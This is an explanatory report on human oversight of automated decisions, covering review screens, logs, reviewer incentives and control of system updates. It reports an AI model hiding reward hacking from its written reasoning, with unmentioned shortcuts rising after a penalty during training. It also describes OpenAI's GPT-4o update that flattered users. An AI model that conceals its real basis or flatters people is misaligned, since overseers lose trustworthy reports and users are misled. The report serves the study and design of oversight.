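To check the citation, the reviewer should open the letter itself, since a quoted excerpt may leave out an important sentence. The text needs to support each part of the claim: that this claimant had earnings, that she had them in March, and that she did not declare them. The reviewer should then read the surrounding paragraphs for exceptions and look for later documents, such as the claimant's reply. Finding later documents is the hardest step, because a list of citations doesn't include evidence that the model did not use. Software can confirm that quoted words appear in a document, but deciding whether they support the claim takes judgement.

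Even a sound citation doesn't prove that the cited passage led the model to its recommendation. This may not matter much in a single case. If the documents justify a refusal and the reviewer has checked them properly, the refusal is justified however the model reached it. But checking citations one at a time can miss a pattern of bias, which matters a great deal. A hiring model could cite a real gap in the CV of every older applicant it rejects while overlooking the same gap in younger ones, and every citation would be accurate. A better check is to change the clues to an applicant's age, run the application again and see whether the recommendation changes.

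Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, and there is good evidence that it sometimes isn't faithful.

Google found an example by accident when a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was also applied to a model's written reasoning during a training run. The shortcuts were cases of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the episode to explain why Google avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Words associated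 with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%.

Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have concluded that it was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which suggests that the penalty itself trained the model to leave them out. This was a small run that was not used in any released model, and its percentages are weak evidence of how often a benefits or hiring system would omit its real basis. But the model omitted about one shortcut in nine even before the penalty had much effect. A reviewer can use written reasoning to find leads to check, but should not take an account that shows no problems as evidence that nothing is wrong.

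### What the screen and the log must hold

A usable review screen puts the evidence path where the reviewer can act on it. It needs:

- the source records, or links that open at the relevant entry, with their origin, date and period;
- values before and after each transformation, with a mark on anything the system estimated or filled in;
- the version of the system and of the rule it applied;
- the main factors or passages, and how often the system is wrong in similar cases;
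- conflicts between records, and important facts that the system did not have;
- a way to get more, such as the applicant's phone number or a button to request a document.

The order in which reviewers see the records and the recommendation also matters. DWP hides its risk score from staff altogether. A deployer could instead show the records first and reveal the recommendation only after the reviewer has recorded a provisional view. However, experiments on cognitive forcing do not establish that this would raise the catch rate.

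The log should preserve the same material as it stood when the reviewer decided. Suppose a loan officer declines an application in March because the screen shows two missed payments, and in April the credit agency deletes them as errors. An auditor who opens the live file in June will see no missed payments and may think the officer was careless. A document that arrives later can also make a poor decision look well founded. De-Arteaga and colleagues could study the Allegheny fault only because they could compare the scores screeners had seen with the correct ones.

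Besides this snapshot, the log should record which documents the reviewer opened, any view they noted beforehand, what they decided and why, and any contact with the person concerned. If the system uses a language model, the log must also keep the exact text the reviewer read, because the model may write something different when given the same file again.

How long to keep the log depends on how late someone might challenge the decision. The AI Act's six-month minimum may be enough for a rejected job application, but a benefit office that can demand money after five years, as in Robodebt, should keep its evidence for at least five years.

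### Secrecy, privacy and overload

A reviewer can find errors in a recommendation without seeing the provider's trade secrets. The Robodebt error could have been found from just the records about the applicant, which are not the provider's secret, and the conversion from yearly to fortnightly income, which has little value as a trade secret. Providers often object that showing how a system works would give away such secrets, but this objection is strongest for a model's internal settings, which are the least useful part to a reviewer. Where a reviewer does need confidential details, the provider can share them under a duty of confidence.

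Fraud detection is a harder case, because people who know which features trigger a flag can avoid them. That is a reason to withhold some details from the public, but not from the staff who review the flags. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme went further and recommended that government departments make the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available for independent expert scrutiny. Experts could examine them without making them public, though the Commission did not specify how in its recommendation.

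Completeness conflicts with privacy. A full path in a child welfare case could include a neighbour's name, a parent's medical history and details about a sibling. Every snapshot in a log is another copy that someone might steal or misuse. A deployer can reduce the risk by keeping one protected copy of each version of a record, linking to it from the log, and limiting who can open it. Reviewers' privacy is also at stake, since a log that shows which pages they opened and for how long is a detailed record of their working day.

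The most practical objection to showing reviewers the evidence is that nobody has time to read it all. An internal Australian government email in Right to Know's *Income Apportionment* (2023) gives an idea of how long checking can take. Officials were rechecking old debts because of a separate problem with how the government had assigned income to fortnights. After 562 debts, the staff's own timings averaged 1 hour 9 minutes for investigation and 3 hours 41 minutes for recalculation. In 132 of the cases, the debt turned out to be unrelated to employment earnings, a fact the data had not made clear.

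Those officials had to reconstruct the path years later, and a system that saves each step as it runs would avoid much of that work. Reviewers still could not examine every step in every case, so the screen should lead with whatever is most likely to change the outcome, such as an estimated income or two records that disagree, and keep the rest a click away. The deployer's choice of what to put first is therefore very important. A Robodebt screen that led with the confirmed A$26,000 and left the division by 26 on a second page would have been accurate, but most reviewers would probably have approved the debt.

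### What the affected person can ask to see

The person affected by a decision is often best placed to check how the evidence led to it, because they know facts such as which fortnights they worked. In the EU, a ruling of February 2025 (C-203/22) gives them a right to much of this information. In that case, an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after the credit assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria automatically assessed the customer's credit standing. The firm would not properly explain the assessment.

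According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. A firm that claims trade secrecy, or wants to protect other people's data, must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the ruling is likely to raise further questions about when and how firms should make these referrals, and to create more work for regulators.

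The court also suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result could be appropriate. This is useful when the data are wrong or the person can change them, but it would have been little help against Robodebt. The woman in the example could have learned that she would have owed nothing if her employer had reported A$2,600 instead of A$26,000, without learning that the department had spread her wages over months when she had no job. The duty to describe the procedure actually applied would have helped her more, because once she knew about the division by 26, she could have pointed to the date her job ended.

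As in the first Uber ruling, a deployer may not owe this explanation if its reviewers take a real part in decisions, even if they relied on a faulty record. SCHUFA narrows this gap for scores. The person may still be able to get a copy of their data, but without the explanation they would have to work out for themselves how the system used it.

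## The authority, time and incentives to disagree

A reviewer who has traced a recommendation back to a faulty record may still approve it. Formal authority is the permission to override, usually written into a policy and built into the software as a button. Usable authority is the ability to override in everyday work, with consequences a reasonable employee would accept. Laws on human oversight mostly require formal authority. A deployer can keep formal authority in place and still remove usable authority through targets, paperwork and the way managers treat staff who disagree.

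### Poland's job centres

The Polish algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories is the best-documented example. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes how it scored the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers came from the job centre's records, and an adviser filled in the other 16 during an interview. About a third of job seekers were placed in the lowest category, which shut them out of nearly all training, subsidised jobs and other help. They had no right of appeal, so the adviser's power to change the category was their main protection.

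Advisers changed 0.58% of the categories. They evidently knew how, since 49.3% had done so at least once. But they had to type a justification only when they changed a category, which took time, and the ministry might inspect what they wrote. The software also showed a warning, highlighted in green, that it registered every change. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade overrides.

The ministry's guidance told advisers they could change a category if a person's attitude seemed not to match their answers, which made the override mainly a defence against cheating. It gave less support to an adviser who thought the algorithm had been too harsh. The reform that introduced the algorithm also gave extra funds to job centres with better results, and they could pay some of this money to staff as bonuses. Moving someone with poor prospects into a category with more help would probably have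 hurt those results.

Advisers also had little time to form a view of their own. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for each adviser. The average interview in December of that year took 5.2 minutes. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less, which left at most 15 seconds for each question the adviser had to fill in.

The 0.58% understates how much advisers affected the results, because they also chose which answers to enter. The list of reasons why someone might struggle to find work did not include homelessness, so one adviser entered "too much competition" for homeless people. Such choices could change a person's category. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, each answer added between 0 and 8 points, and anyone with more than 59 points went into the lowest category. Suppose a woman has 55 points when the adviser asks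 whether she expects to find work on her own, and she replies that she hopes so but needs the job centre to find her something. The adviser could tick that she has a chance but needs support, which adds no points and keeps her in the middle category, or that the job centre should find her work, which adds 7 points and moves her to the lowest one.

An adviser could therefore change the outcome without writing a justification or triggering the warning. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that some advisers adjusted categories to suit the person in front of them, while many others followed the computer's result. Making overrides harder pushes some disagreement into adjustments whose reasons nobody records, so both prejudice and kindness are hard to detect.

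In an official evaluation, 44% of job centre staff called the tool useless in their everyday work. Poland's constitutional court ruled against the law behind it in 2018, and the government stopped using the tool the next year. The Supreme Audit Office had found that excluding people in the lowest category from help was discriminatory, which may have affected 300,000 to 400,000 people a year. Easier overrides would have helped some of them, but advisers could not override the policy of offering the lowest category almost nothing.

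Research on oversight has concentrated on the mental limits that lead people to rely on machines too much. In *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same advisers, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that this leaves out the policy, the organisation, the technology and the professional standing of the staff. The Polish figures support her, because a warning on the screen and a caseload of 234 would deter even an adviser with no automation bias from disagreeing with the system.

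### Seconds per case

Throughput targets, like those for Robodebt notices, can make the override button useless. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied claims in bulk, at an average of about 1.2 seconds each. Cigna disputed the report. Because the figure is an average, the doctors probably signed off whole batches without opening the files, rather than glancing at each claim for a second. A doctor has the training to recognise a wrong denial and the authority to stop it, but can't use either without time to read the claim.

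The time a reviewer needs depends on the question. The EDPS gives the example of someone checking a system that sorts photographs. Confirming that a picture shows a person driving takes a moment, but deciding whether it shows a driving offence takes judgement. A deployer that bases its targets on the first kind of task but assigns the second leaves reviewers too little time to judge, so in effect they have to agree with the system.

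### Who gets the blame

Police in Spain use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. EDPS reports that an external audit found officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The system may have been right that often, but an officer also has a personal reason to agree. If someone gets hurt, she can point to the system if she followed its recommendation, but the mistake is hers if she didn't.

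The effect of lopsided blame is easy to calculate. Suppose a reviewer only wants to stay out of trouble. Let *p* be the probability, as she sees it, that the recommendation is wrong. Let *A* be the blame for approving a wrong recommendation, *B* the blame for overriding a right one, and *C* the trouble of doing the paperwork for an override. She will override only if

*p* × *A* > (1 − *p*) × *B* + *C*

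which is the same as

*p* > (*B* + *C*) / (*A* + *B*).

If bad approvals and bad overrides bring equal blame and overriding takes no paperwork, the reviewer overrides whenever the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. If a bad approval brings one unit of blame (*A* = 1), a bad override brings four (*B* = 4), and the paperwork counts as half a unit, she overrides only when she is more than 90% sure the recommendation is wrong. If the paperwork counts as a full unit, she would have to be more than 100% sure, so she never overrides, even though the system still lets her.

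Most reviewers care about the people in their files, so they will sometimes go to some trouble to prevent a wrong. The calculation still shows why small burdens matter so much when blame is lopsided, and how a deployer can make overrides more likely by increasing *A*, the blame for careless approval. That blame is usually low because few wrong approvals come to light, particularly if the person affected gives up or never learns what happened.

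### The moral crumple zone

When a harm is too public to ignore, even a reviewer who followed the system may get the blame. The anthropologist M. C. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to a failure absorbs the blame despite having little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

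IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments, but doctors formally made every treatment decision. EDPS reports that the system recommended unsafe or incorrect treatments in a number of cases, and that its providers had relied on oncologists to catch the errors. Many of those oncologists lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it with confidence, so their approval risked being symbolic.

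The person at the controls may also deserve some of the blame. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on her phone. US crash investigators found that her distraction kept her from acting in time, but they also faulted Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers attentive. Even a careless operator can take blame that belongs to those who assigned them a job that people are known to do badly.

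Fear of becoming a scapegoat is a poor incentive for careful review, because blame comes rarely, long after most of the decisions, and falls on people who often could not have done better with what they had. It can also lead reviewers to protect themselves instead of the claimant, for instance by noting on every file that they followed the system.

### When disagreeing is free

An experiment from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre came close to removing these obstacles. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to pay back, and the professionals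 earned more if they picked someone who had done well. About a third chose without help, another third had advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" system that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Participants did not have to justify an override or answer to a manager. They followed the generic system as readily as the fair system, even though the researchers had told them that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

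Participants didn't follow either system very closely. When a system rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. Even so, the advice changed which applicants were disadvantaged. Professionals without a system somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair system and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair one did not reduce bias by nationality. Participants' own preferences for a gender or nationality affected their choices about equally in all three groups.

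The experiment shows that not every override is a success. People who are free to disagree will sometimes do so to favour applicants like themselves, so a deployer has good cause to ask them to explain their overrides and to look for patterns. The experiment also shows that freedom to disagree does not ensure that people override the recommendations that are mistaken.

Afterwards, 13 participants volunteered for interviews and workshops. When fairness conflicted with their company's interests, they put the company first. They saw themselves as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. EDPS reports this alongside the main results, but it does not come from the experiment, in which participants did not answer to an employer. Thirteen volunteers can't show how common this attitude is, but they make it plausible that a reviewer may approve an unfair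 recommendation without feeling pressured, because approving it seems to be the job.

The interviewees also wanted more guidance on when to override, and feedback on whether their decisions turned out well. Some reviewers are unsure whether they may disagree at all. In Spain's Basque Country, judges use a risk tool for partner violence that was first designed for the police. Judges have considerable formal authority, but according to the EDPS, they and the police often lacked the training to interpret the tool and were uncertain how to use its scores.

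### Losing the skill to disagree

Reviewers who stop doing a task themselves may gradually lose the knowledge they need to challenge a system that does it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the stronger claim in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They write about AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, but Bainbridge described the same mechanism in plant operators. Even experts are vulnerable, especially just outside their own field, as when an experienced programmer supervises an agent working in an unfamiliar programming language.

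Practice at making decisions without the system affects a reviewer's incentive to disagree with it, as well as the ability to do so. A caseworker who has only ever approved the system's figures is unlikely to risk a reprimand over a vague doubt, whereas one who has calculated hundreds of benefit claims by hand can tell a manager exactly why a figure is wrong.

Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns people who use AI to do a task, not people who review its recommendations. One study they mention found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They call this initial evidence, and it does not show that a caseworker gets worse at reading files. The claim that skills fade without practice is much older and safer than the claim that reviewing itself weakens them.

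Mitchell and colleagues also describe how weak review could make a system harder to review. Developers often treat users' approval as a sign that a system did well, and may train it on that approval. A tired reviewer approves whatever reads smoothly, so the system could learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues do not measure this effect. But DWP's fraud model learns from its own staff's refusals, so reviewers' decisions are already used to train systems that affect people's lives.

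### Remedies

The better-tested remedies target how reviewers think. Asking them to record their own view first has had mixed results in experiments, and EDPS cites research in which people who saw a system fail during training showed less automation bias. The case for changing workloads, paperwork and blame rests mostly on what has gone wrong without such changes. Mitchell and colleagues offer the fullest list of these remedies, including breaks, rotation, separate roles and better incentives, but their position paper does not test them.

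A deployer can protect reviewers' time by capping the number of cases each one handles and leaving contested cases out of its productivity figures. Mitchell and colleagues propose removing targets that reward volume, enforcing breaks, and dividing long or high-stakes work among several people. A minimum time per case is easier to announce but also easier to get around, since a reviewer can open a file and wait without reading it.

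Extra time also works better if reviewers know where to spend it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) report on four small workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's marking of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline marks. They also wanted a clear account of their responsibilities and a chance to talk to other reviewers. These opinions come from a short exercise and don't show that any of the preferred methods catches more errors.

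**Equal documentation.** Poland's advisers had to explain only their disagreements. Dropping that requirement would have made overrides easier but hidden the kind of bias that Gaudeul and colleagues found. It would be better to ask reviewers for the same short note whether they agree or disagree, naming the fact that settled the case. This removes most of *C* in the calculation above, because the reviewer has to write something whatever she decides. But an overloaded office may paste the same sentence into every approval. A deployer short of time could ask for full reasons in a random sample of cases, chosen before the reviewer decides, so that disagreeing never triggers the extra work.

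**Protection from reprisal.** EDPS points out that reviewers can use their authority only if they do not fear open or unspoken consequences. A written promise of protection is only a start, because the Polish managers who discouraged overrides did so without any formal penalty. The promise should cover overrides that turn out to be wrong, as long as the reviewer had a sensible reason at the time, but not careless approval. After a failure, EDPS would have investigators first ask why the procedures and the number of alerts made a mistake likely, and only then why one person missed it.

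Monitoring can undermine this protection. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviewers speed up, disagree less or stop asking for information as they tire. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, that managers may reuse the data to judge performance, and that people tend to game any measure that becomes a target. A reviewer who knows her manager wants more overrides may produce them even when the cases don't warrant them. It would be safer to use the data to adjust workloads and keep it out of individual appraisals.

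**Escalation routes.** A reviewer who has a serious doubt but no time to resolve it needs to be able to pass the case to someone with the time to investigate and the power to decide. The recommendation should not take effect in the meantime. Reviewers must also be able to disagree without escalating. In Allegheny County, call screeners needed a supervisor's approval only to go against a flag, so the extra step discouraged only disagreement. There may be good reasons for that when a child could be in danger, but a deployer should choose this imbalance deliberately and check what harm it does to the families investigated as a result.

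Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who benefits from an approval should oversee it. For example, a Polish manager whose office earned bonuses for good results would not have been neutral about an adviser's request to move a difficult case into a better category.

Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers regularly do the underlying task unaided, or rotate between assisted and unassisted work. A benefits office could give each caseworker a few files a week without the system's flag or recommendation. This would keep skills in use and help newer staff learn them, and the office could compare the unaided decisions with the system's. But the exercise takes time, and the people in those files may get worse decisions if the system is usually more accurate than the staff. Practising on closed cases avoids that risk and lets caseworkers find out whether they were right, but they can't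 ring the claimant to ask about a missing payslip.

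## The power to block, freeze or reverse system updates

An update can make a reviewer's knowledge of where a system fails out of date, as happened to the radiologist when the provider updated her scan-reading tool. She can still override any report, but she has to notice the error first. Control over individual cases is therefore incomplete without some control over changes to the system.

### Five powers

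| Power | What it does | Who could hold it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Replaces the recommendation in one case | The reviewer | The next case may have the same error |
| Emergency stop | Takes the system out of use at once | A duty manager, or any reviewer if delay could cause serious harm | Staff need another way to decide cases |
| Update veto | Refuses a proposed change | A named manager at the deployer, or a regulator | Useless without advance notice |
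| Freeze | Holds the system at its current version | The deployer, if it controls the software or has a contract that allows it | The current version goes out of date |
| Rollback | Returns the system to an earlier version | Whoever runs the software, often the provider | Past decisions stay as they are |

Freezing a system blocks every change until someone lifts the freeze, whereas a veto blocks only one. Unlike a stopped system, a frozen one keeps making recommendations. The AI Act's article on human oversight covers overriding and stopping a system, but neither it nor the article on deployers' duties gives deployers the right to refuse an update.

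Individual reviewers are poorly placed to hold a veto, because if each chose a version, their office would treat similar claimants differently. In the hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, a governance committee can limit the tool to certain patient groups, and the clinical lead can suspend it for the affected conditions and report the fault to the vendor. The committee or the clinical lead could suitably hold a veto over the vendor's next version, because they see results across many patients. The radiologist should still be able to ask for a freeze and get an answer.

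### How a more accurate system can lead to more errors

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested how updates affected online workers. The workers played a game in which an AI called Marvin labelled objects as defective or not. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. Workers who didn't trust Marvin could get the right answer another way, but earned nothing for that object. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so someone who always accepted its labels would break even. Workers made money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

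Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some workers, the update introduced no new errors, so Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. These workers did better than before. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it had got right. Until they learned the new pattern, these workers did worse than those who had received no update.

The workers saw the result of every choice immediately. A benefits caseworker may never find out whether a refusal was right, so relearning could take her much longer. But she depends less than they did on knowing how the system tends to behave, because she can read the file and form her own view. The workers could not judge the objects themselves.

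Bansal and colleagues measure how far an update preserves what users have learned with a compatibility score:

compatibility score = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version gets right

A compatibility score of 1 means that the update broke nothing that used to work. A test of real models compared one version trained on 200 examples with a new version trained on 5,000. For one type of model that predicted deaths in hospital, predictive performance rose from 0.68 to 0.77 on a standard measure (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but the compatibility score was only 0.40. The same type of model had compatibility scores of 0.66 for credit risk and 0.72 for reoffending. A version trained on 200 examples is very crude, so ordinary updates probably break less.

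Developers can reduce the damage by adding a penalty for new errors during training:

total penalty = ordinary penalty for errors + λ × extra penalty for errors on cases the old version got right

A larger λ makes the new version more compatible. In these tests, developers could gain some compatibility with almost no loss of accuracy, but pushing for high compatibility made the new version less accurate.

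Suppose a benefits system errs on 100 of 1,000 cases, all involving irregular earnings. Reviewers know this weakness well and fix 80 of the errors. A new version handles irregular earnings correctly but errs on 60 other cases because it mistakes housemates for couples. Reviewers have never had to watch for this and fix only 12. The update therefore reduces the system's errors but increases the number of people left with a wrong decision from 20 to 48.

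| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| System's errors in 1,000 cases | 100 | 60 |
| Errors reviewers fix | 80 | 12 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 20% |
| Errors left | 20 | 48 |

The new version makes 40% fewer errors than the old one, yet more than twice as many claimants get a wrong decision. The compatibility score hardly reflects this. It is 93%, because the new version is still right in 840 of the 900 cases that the old version got right. *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm* (2026) reports that other researchers have proposed a measure that focuses on errors. Such a measure would be more useful here, because all 60 of the new version's errors are new.

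If reviewers kept changing the recommendations for the same 80 irregular earners out of habit, they would now be overriding correct ones, and the total would reach 128 instead of 48. Most reviewers would probably notice before long, but only if someone told them what had changed or they checked each file afresh.

The best use of a veto here is to delay the update until reviewers know about the housemates, not to refuse it for good. Once reviewers catch 40 of the 60 new errors, mistakes are back down to 20. If they learn to catch 80% of the new errors, only 12 remain.

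### Data, thresholds, prompts and search

If a deployer controls only the model version, the system's recommendations can still change, as when Robodebt put different information into an unchanged calculation. Changing a threshold can matter as much as changing the model. If an office lowers the score at which it flags a claim, and flags rise from 500 to 1,000 a week, the same number of reviewers will have half as long for each file. The catch rate may then fall even though the model is identical.

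In systems built on a language model, the prompt includes standing instructions from the deployer or provider. An added instruction to keep summaries short might cause a summary to leave out an exemption. Updates can also change the software that searches a file for relevant passages. Irankhah and Arif (2026), in *RAGFlip*, replaced an older keyword search with three newer methods on three collections of questions. Every replacement found relevant passages for more questions overall. But when the software returned one passage per question, the replacements failed on between 8.6% and 37.5% of the questions for which the old search had found a relevant passage.

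Returning ten passages reduced the losses to between 1.9% and 12.4%. One collection had questions that drew on more than one passage. When Irankhah and Arif counted a search as successful only if it found all the relevant passages, the loss on that collection rose from about 2% to between 12.3% and 17.3%. These were encyclopedia questions, but the same difficulty arises with a benefit file when a summary must draw on both the office's letter and the claimant's reply.

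It would help if software could identify the cases an update had broken as they came in. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for a signal that could do this in five updates to openly available language models. The updates raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points, but on one set of programming tasks, each new version failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems that the old version had solved. The new model's confidence predicted such failures fairly well on some tasks and poorly on others, and no alternative worked everywhere.

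Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest tenth of cases back to the old version. This repaired some broken answers but also threw away correct new ones, and only one of the three trials they describe in detail produced a clear net gain. A deployer therefore needs to check for broken answers before release, using cases with known answers.

### An update from notice to rollback

Before any update, the provider should tell the deployer what will change, why, and which weaknesses it has found. A change log should record each change to the model, data, thresholds, prompts and search, with a date and version number. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on medical software, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), asks manufacturers how users will see which version produced each output, and whether users can read the new documentation beforehand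 or opt out of the update.

Reviewers need update notices they can use. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse, and other research in which merely telling users about an update helped repair their trust after a failure. Repairing trust is of doubtful benefit if the system has new faults. A notice such as "version 4.2 may treat housemates as couples" is more useful than "version 4.2 improves accuracy", which would probably make reviewers less careful, because it tells them what to check.

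The deployer then does a trial run, putting the same past cases through both versions without affecting anyone. The recorded outcomes are a poor standard for judging the versions, because reviewers may have followed the old version's mistakes. Experts should decide the cases again, without knowing which version recommended what. For yes-or-no decisions, they can find out which version makes fewer errors by examining only the cases where the two disagree, which is 160 out of 1,000 in the invented example. This would miss errors that both versions make, so experts should also check a sample of the cases where the versions agree.

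The deployer should then compare the errors by group and by type. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 claimants are under 25 and 45 of the 60 new errors fall on them. The new version is wrong for 30% of young claimants and for fewer than 2% of everyone else, a difference that can't be seen in the overall error rate of 6%. FDA also asks manufacturers how they will ensure that a gain in one respect, such as finding more disease, doesn't cause an unacceptable loss in another, such as more false alarms. Small groups need extra cases, because a version that makes no errors on 30 people could still have a true error rate as high as 10% for people like them.

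Somebody then has to approve or refuse the update, and the log should include their name. They need the trial results and the authority to refuse, and they should not have a bonus that depends on the launch date. A committee can advise, but each member may assume that another has checked, as with Uber's two sign-offs.

In a staged release, the new version handles a small share of cases before it handles the rest. Obvious or common faults show up quickly, but subtle ones take longer. If an office decides 1,000 cases a week and starts by giving 5% of them to the new version described above, it would expect about three errors from that version in the first week, too few to show that housemates are the problem. Similar claimants also get different versions during the stage, so the deployer should assign cases at random and keep the stage short.

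Before the release starts, the deployer should write down the conditions that will halt it, while nobody has a reason to explain away bad results. The conditions might be a doubling of the override rate in any group, one wrongful refusal that leaves someone without money for food, or a missing data feed. A duty manager should be able to halt the release without waiting for a meeting.

Rollback works only if the deployer or provider has kept the old model along with its prompts, thresholds and data formats. It does not correct wrong decisions already made with the faulty version, so the deployer should use its logs to find every case that version processed, decide those cases again and tell the people affected.

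### CrowdStrike's July 2024 update

CrowdStrike sells security software that companies install on their computers. Its customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind the latest release of the main program, so that others would run into any faults first. On 19 July 2024, the company sent out a small file to help the program recognise new attacks. CrowdStrike classed such files as content and did not apply the delay setting to them, so the file also reached customers who had chosen to wait.

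A faulty file that CrowdStrike sent to everyone at once made Windows computers crash. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected, including many at airlines, hospitals and banks. A bug in CrowdStrike's checking software had let the file through. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not start up properly to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

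The customers' delay setting resembled a freeze, but it covered only what CrowdStrike called a version. A benefits office whose contract froze only "the model" would be just as exposed to a new threshold or prompt. The contract should define an update as any change that could alter the recommendation for the same person with the same records. Releasing CrowdStrike's update in stages would almost certainly have limited the damage, because the first few machines would have crashed straight away. CrowdStrike later promised to release these files in stages and to let customers control when they received them.

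### OpenAI's April 2025 rollback

A staged release helps less when the people running it measure the wrong thing. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubtful ideas. By OpenAI's account, the new version had done well on standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model behaved slightly oddly, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead.

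Within days, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, then restored the earlier version over about 24 hours. It later called the release a mistake and said it would let concerns like those its testers had raised block a launch, even when the measured results were good.

The trial was badly suited to catching this fault, because people tend to like flattery. A benefits office could make the same mistake by judging a new version on how often reviewers agree with it. A version that wrote more persuasive summaries would pass easily and might lower the catch rate. It would be better to test reviewers on cases whose right answers the office already knows. The episode also supports giving a veto to people who have a well-founded worry but no statistics to support it.

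### When the provider hosts the model

ChatGPT's users could complain about the new version, but only OpenAI could restore the old one. Deployers that rent a language model running on the provider's computers are in a similar position. Many providers offer dated versions that they promise not to change, and a deployer can specify one in each request. A deployer that asks for the "latest" version instead lets the provider decide when each update happens.

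Using a dated version of a model freezes the system only if the provider keeps its promise not to change that version. The contract should therefore cover changes to filters and standing instructions, and require the provider to give enough notice of an update for a trial run and to keep the old and new versions available during it. To check that the provider is keeping its promise, the deployer can run the same few hundred past cases through the system every day. Language models often give different answers to identical requests, so the deployer first needs to measure the normal variation and then look for changes that exceed it.

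If the provider refuses such terms, the deployer can reject an update only by no longer using the model. It can credibly threaten to do so only if it can switch to another model or have staff decide the cases. A deployer that runs an openly available model on its own computers can keep a version for as long as it likes, but must handle security and maintenance itself.

### Changes a regulator approves in advance

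In the United States, FDA can block some updates to medical software, because a manufacturer generally needs its authorisation before making a significant change. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get permission for specific future changes when it first submits the product. Under FDA's 2025 guidance, as in the 2024 version, the plan has three parts: a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The test methods must include pass marks that the manufacturer sets beforehand.

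In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the software to reduce false alarms, as long as its ability to detect instability stays within a set margin of the original. If a retrained version passes, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. If that version can also predict instability before it starts, the manufacturer must apply again to advertise this, because the plan did not cover prediction.

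Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung disease, went through an update of this kind. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the statistical targets set for the original, using data from patients who were not in its training set. The protocol also required a comparison with the old version within subgroups before release. Such plans are still unusual. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had one.

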